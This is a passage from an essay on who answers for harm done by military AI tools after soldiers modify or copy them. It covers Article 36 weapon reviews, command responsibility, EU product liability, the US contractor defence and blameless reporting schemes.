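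In practice, people often blame a single party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the human absorbs blame and protects the technology and the people behind it. In one of the paper's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light showed that a valve had received the signal to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open, and they still received much of the blame.

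A rule that users must verify everything an AI tool produces can create a crumple zone, because it makes them answer for errors they have no practical way to find. The second battalion's commander could not have told from the ranking alone that one company had logged too few faults. But Elish chose prominent accidents, which show that blame can fall unfairly on the nearest person, not how often it does. Sometimes the nearest person is at fault, as a commander who sends out trucks without an inspection may be.

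Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that armies already have a way to divide responsibility. He argued that superiors set the limits within which their subordinates act, and that superiors can answer for machines in the same way. This works if a superior decides to use the machine. But the assistant spread from one battalion to another, and the lowest-ranking officer in command of both may never have heard of it. The army as an institution can still answer for the harm, because it can explain what happened, compensate the soldier and change its rules even if no individual deserves much blame.

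### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

International law requires some checks before any harm occurs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the treaty, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to do so.

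The treaty doesn't define "new", so states and lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon needs another review. In *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty to review covers any weapon modified after it has passed a review. Britain's policy calls for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as altering network defence software so that it also attacks an intruder's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count.

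Other proposals also try to separate large changes from small ones. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) bases the distinction on whether a weapon's mission, purpose or performance changes. An artillery shell altered to scatter small bombs would need a new review, but a slightly longer range might not require one. The institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) recommends a distinction from the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, between "significant" changes and "minor" ones that don't affect how a tool operates. It notes that the boundary is hard to define. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a commentary by British barristers, warns that using the same system against a different class of target may count as a large change.

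Under US Army rules, a weapon's legal review stops being valid once the fielded weapon is no longer the system described in the review request. Soldiers who modify a weapon can therefore invalidate its review without knowing there was one. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discuss an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that recognition software misses them. A unit may need to update the software within hours, and they think the Army's central review office can't review changes that quickly. They suggest letting unit lawyers make preliminary reviews, or having the central office review a base system and a regional headquarters review changes to it.

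W. Hays Parks, who reviewed the Army's weapons from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog caused by the review process. His experience suggests that legal review isn't always slow, though few weapons of his time could change within a few hours. A more serious objection to local review, from Buchan, is that commanders and their legal advisers may not understand an AI system well enough to judge it. A reasonable compromise is for a unit's lawyer to decide whether a change needs a full review, with an engineer available to explain what the change does.

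Article 36 probably doesn't cover the maintenance assistant. Buchan counts software as a means of warfare if it helps to identify targets, even when a person makes the final decision, but not if it only maps terrain or helps with navigation. Ranking friendly companies is closer to mapping or navigation. If a staff officer asked the same assistant to rank enemy depots for attack, states that follow Buchan's reading would have to review it. The United States might not, because it reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

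### What a commander should have known

Command responsibility is a doctrine of criminal law. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew about it, or had information that should have led them to conclude this, and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. Under the Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if they "should have known" about the crime.

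Courts have treated a commander's ignorance differently under these rules. In the Čelebići case of 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required proof that the superior had information giving some warning. Neglecting to look for information was not enough. In the Bemba case, judges at the International Criminal Court read the Rome Statute as requiring superiors to make more active efforts to find out.

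A commander's liability for harm done with a modified weapon could therefore depend largely on the platform's records. If the platform warns a commander that soldiers have altered a targeting tool since its approval, and the soldiers later use it to attack civilians deliberately, the warning could help show that the commander had reason to act. Under the Čelebići standard, a commander who receives no warnings is safer from liability, which gives commanders a reason to avoid them. An army can correct this by making commanders responsible for asking whether a tool has changed.

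The doctrine wouldn't apply to the convoy, because an inaccurate ranking isn't a war crime and software isn't a subordinate. The commander could still face ordinary discipline. In American military law, dereliction of duty covers people who neglect a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about. A commander plainly has a duty to keep trucks safe. It is much less clear whether the commander also has a duty to investigate an AI tool's history, since the tool counts as approved.

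Published warnings may help establish what a user should have known. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* discusses system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and weaknesses. If a developer reports in a card that a model has become worse at a task, a company that uses the model for that task may struggle to claim it didn't know. The same reasoning could apply to an army's central AI office, but it would be harsh to expect a convoy commander to have read the card.

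### Europe's rule for people who modify products

Victims need compensation for costs such as medical bills, which punishing someone does not provide. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this need for products, including software, that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

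Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk. The AI Act has a similar rule for deployers who become providers, but that rule determines who must assess the system beforehand rather than who pays for an injury.

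Suppose a civilian haulage firm has the same maintenance assistant, which its supplier sold for summarising repairs. The firm begins using it to decide which trucks are fit for the road, and a truck with bad brakes hits a cyclist. The firm has changed the assistant's purpose and created a new hazard, so it would probably count as the manufacturer of the modified assistant. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its change didn't affect, for example if the supplier's original software dropped every repair dated 29 February.

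The cyclist may also have a claim against the supplier. Under the Directive, manufacturers stay liable for software within their control, including changes by others that they authorise or consent to. A supplier that sells a toolkit and invites customers to build whatever they like has arguably consented to a wide range of changes. Courts have yet to decide how far such consent extends, but the rule gives suppliers a reason to state which modifications they allow. If both companies are liable, the cyclist can recover the full amount from either.

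Under the Directive, the court also presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has properly requested, unless the defendant can prove otherwise. A firm that can't show which version of its system was running will find it difficult to rebut that presumption.

Two limits keep most soldiers' tools outside these rules. The rules cover only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, which would not normally include one battalion copying another's assistant. They also provide compensation only for death, injury, and damage to certain property and data, so a soldier who lost a promotion because of a tool like VECTOR would have no claim under the Directive.

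### The American contractor defence

American suppliers of military equipment have a special defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

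The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against fighting ability, and that juries shouldn't second-guess the government's choice. They added the third condition because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to protect its contract. Justice William Brennan objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp". Later courts have refused to count a rubber stamp as approval, which matters for AI tools that inherit approval without being reviewed.

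A supplier fails the second condition if it delivers equipment that departs from the specification. Justia's *CACI No. 1246*, an annotated jury instruction from California, quotes a test of whether the defect exists independently of the design, as it does when a part is badly made. Software copies are normally identical, so the more likely problem is a change of version. If the government approved one version of a model and the supplier replaced it without permission, the supplier would probably lose the defence for any fault the new version introduced.

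Liability is different when the military makes the change. In the Second Circuit case *Lewis v. Babcock Industries, Inc.* (1993), the Air Force had worked with another contractor to redesign the windshield of an F-111 jet. Clips on the new windshield cut the coating of a cable that connected the crew's escape capsule to its parachute, and the cable rusted. The Air Force had discovered this by 1980, but it ordered more of the same cable and told its mechanics to be careful. In 1987 Scott Lewis ejected over England, the cable broke, and he injured his spine on landing. The court protected the original suppliers from liability because the Air Force had reordered the cable knowing its weakness.

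That decision depends on what the government knew. A sergeant may change an AI assistant without the Army's procurement officials knowing, and a court might not treat the sergeant's knowledge as the government's approval. It is also hard to prove who caused a failure when both the contractor and the military have repaired a system. Boyle's father made a second claim, that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the helicopter's flight controls, but it failed because he couldn't show that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, had caused the malfunction. Without a version history, a person injured by a shared AI tool would face the same problem.

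The defence is also weak for standard commercial products. The majority in Boyle's case gave the example of a helicopter that the government orders by model number, without considering how the hatch opens. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine justices repeated that the defence generally doesn't cover stock products or defects that the specifications don't address. A commercial language model on GenAI.mil seems closer to a stock product than to the helicopter in Boyle's case, though its contract may contain detailed requirements.

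Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered brain injuries in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. Army investigators found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for watching him. The Supreme Court let Hencely's claim proceed because the Army had not authorised the conduct he complained of. The three dissenters feared that such cases would draw courts into judging military decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could still restore broader protection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they accept.

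Responsibility is also harder to assign when a product combines parts from different sources. *Has the law of products liability kept up* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025) describes an Army headset for which Microsoft made the hardware and Anduril now supplies the software. If the connection between the hardware and software fails, it is unclear which company would answer for it. A soldier's agent may combine a commercial model, a government platform and the soldier's own instructions, and nobody wrote a specification for the combination.

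The soldier in the convoy would probably recover nothing in court. Since a 1950 decision called Feres, American service members have been unable to sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. A civilian driver hit by the same truck could at least try to sue the government for negligence. The model's supplier might lack the contractor defence, but the soldier would still have to prove that the model was defective, and the supplier could reply that the model accurately ranked the records it received. The soldier's compensation would have to come from medical care and disability benefits, and only the Army's own rules would give anyone a reason to prevent the next accident.

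### Choosing an owner

Here, a tool's owner is whoever must know what it does, test it after changes and switch it off if necessary. The Army's low-code memo already requires each application to have an owner, but who owns it matters a great deal once the author leaves or somebody copies it.

| Owner | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Understands the tool and can fix it quickly | Moves to another post and can't supervise copies |
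| Adopting unit | Knows its own records and how it uses the answers | May not understand the tool, and repeats other units' testing |
| Platform | Can see versions, warn users and stop every copy | Can't judge whether thousands of tools suit their local jobs |
| New permanent owner once use spreads | Can pay for maintenance and testing | Arrives late, and never reaches a dangerous tool with few users |

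A tool's author is the natural owner at first, but becomes a poor one after moving to another posting. If postings last two years and people build tools at random points during them, a quarter of authors will leave within six months of building one, and half within a year. Ownership should therefore belong to a post, such as the battalion's maintenance officer, so that it passes automatically to the next person who holds it.

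When a second battalion copies a modified system, the copy should have its own owner. Before the battalion could share its copy, the platform could ask the holder of a named post there to accept responsibility for it, and show that person which uses the original testers had covered. The sergeant would then have no continuing duty to a unit they had never met. The second battalion's maintenance officer would have to check whether the ranking suited local records, which the officer can do better than the sergeant or the platform's staff.

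The platform's owner should remain responsible for whatever the units can't see or control, including the model version, the permissions and the list of copies. If the first battalion finds that the ranking favours companies with poor records, the platform's owner has to pass the warning on. A permanent team can take over a tool that becomes popular, as Joyce proposes, but the existing owners should keep their duties until that team formally accepts the job. Otherwise a tool could go months without an owner.

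### Reporting without blame

Owners can only look after changes that they hear about. Punishing people for unreported changes may deter some of them, but it can also teach the rest to hide their work. Suppose reporting a change costs a soldier *R* in delay, questions and possible discipline. If the soldier keeps quiet, there is a chance *p* that somebody finds out, followed by a penalty *F*. A soldier who thinks only of these costs will report the change if

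*R* < *p* × *F*

If one hidden change in fifty is discovered, the penalty must be more than fifty times the burden of reporting to deter hiding. If a report means a day of answering questions, the penalty must be worth more than fifty days of work. An army can more easily reduce the burden of reporting, or use the platform's records to make discovery more likely.

Aviation makes it less risky to report mistakes by offering a limited amnesty. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator can still find that someone who reported a mistake broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or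 accidents.

An army could not copy these conditions unchanged, because a rule that protects only inadvertent acts would exclude nearly every operator modification. The sergeant, for example, connected the messaging system on purpose. The amnesty would have to cover deliberate changes that people made in good faith and reported promptly, and exclude anyone who bypassed a block or lied about what a tool did. It should protect the person but leave the platform's owner free to switch off a dangerous connection that same day.

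Some builders might take more risks if they knew a report would protect them. A short reporting deadline helps prevent this, as does refusing a second amnesty for the same kind of change. Reports made after an injury need different treatment, since investigators have to find out what happened and the victim is owed an explanation. Even then, punishing whoever speaks first would make the next investigation harder. The contractor defence similarly protects a supplier only if it has told the government about the dangers it knows of.
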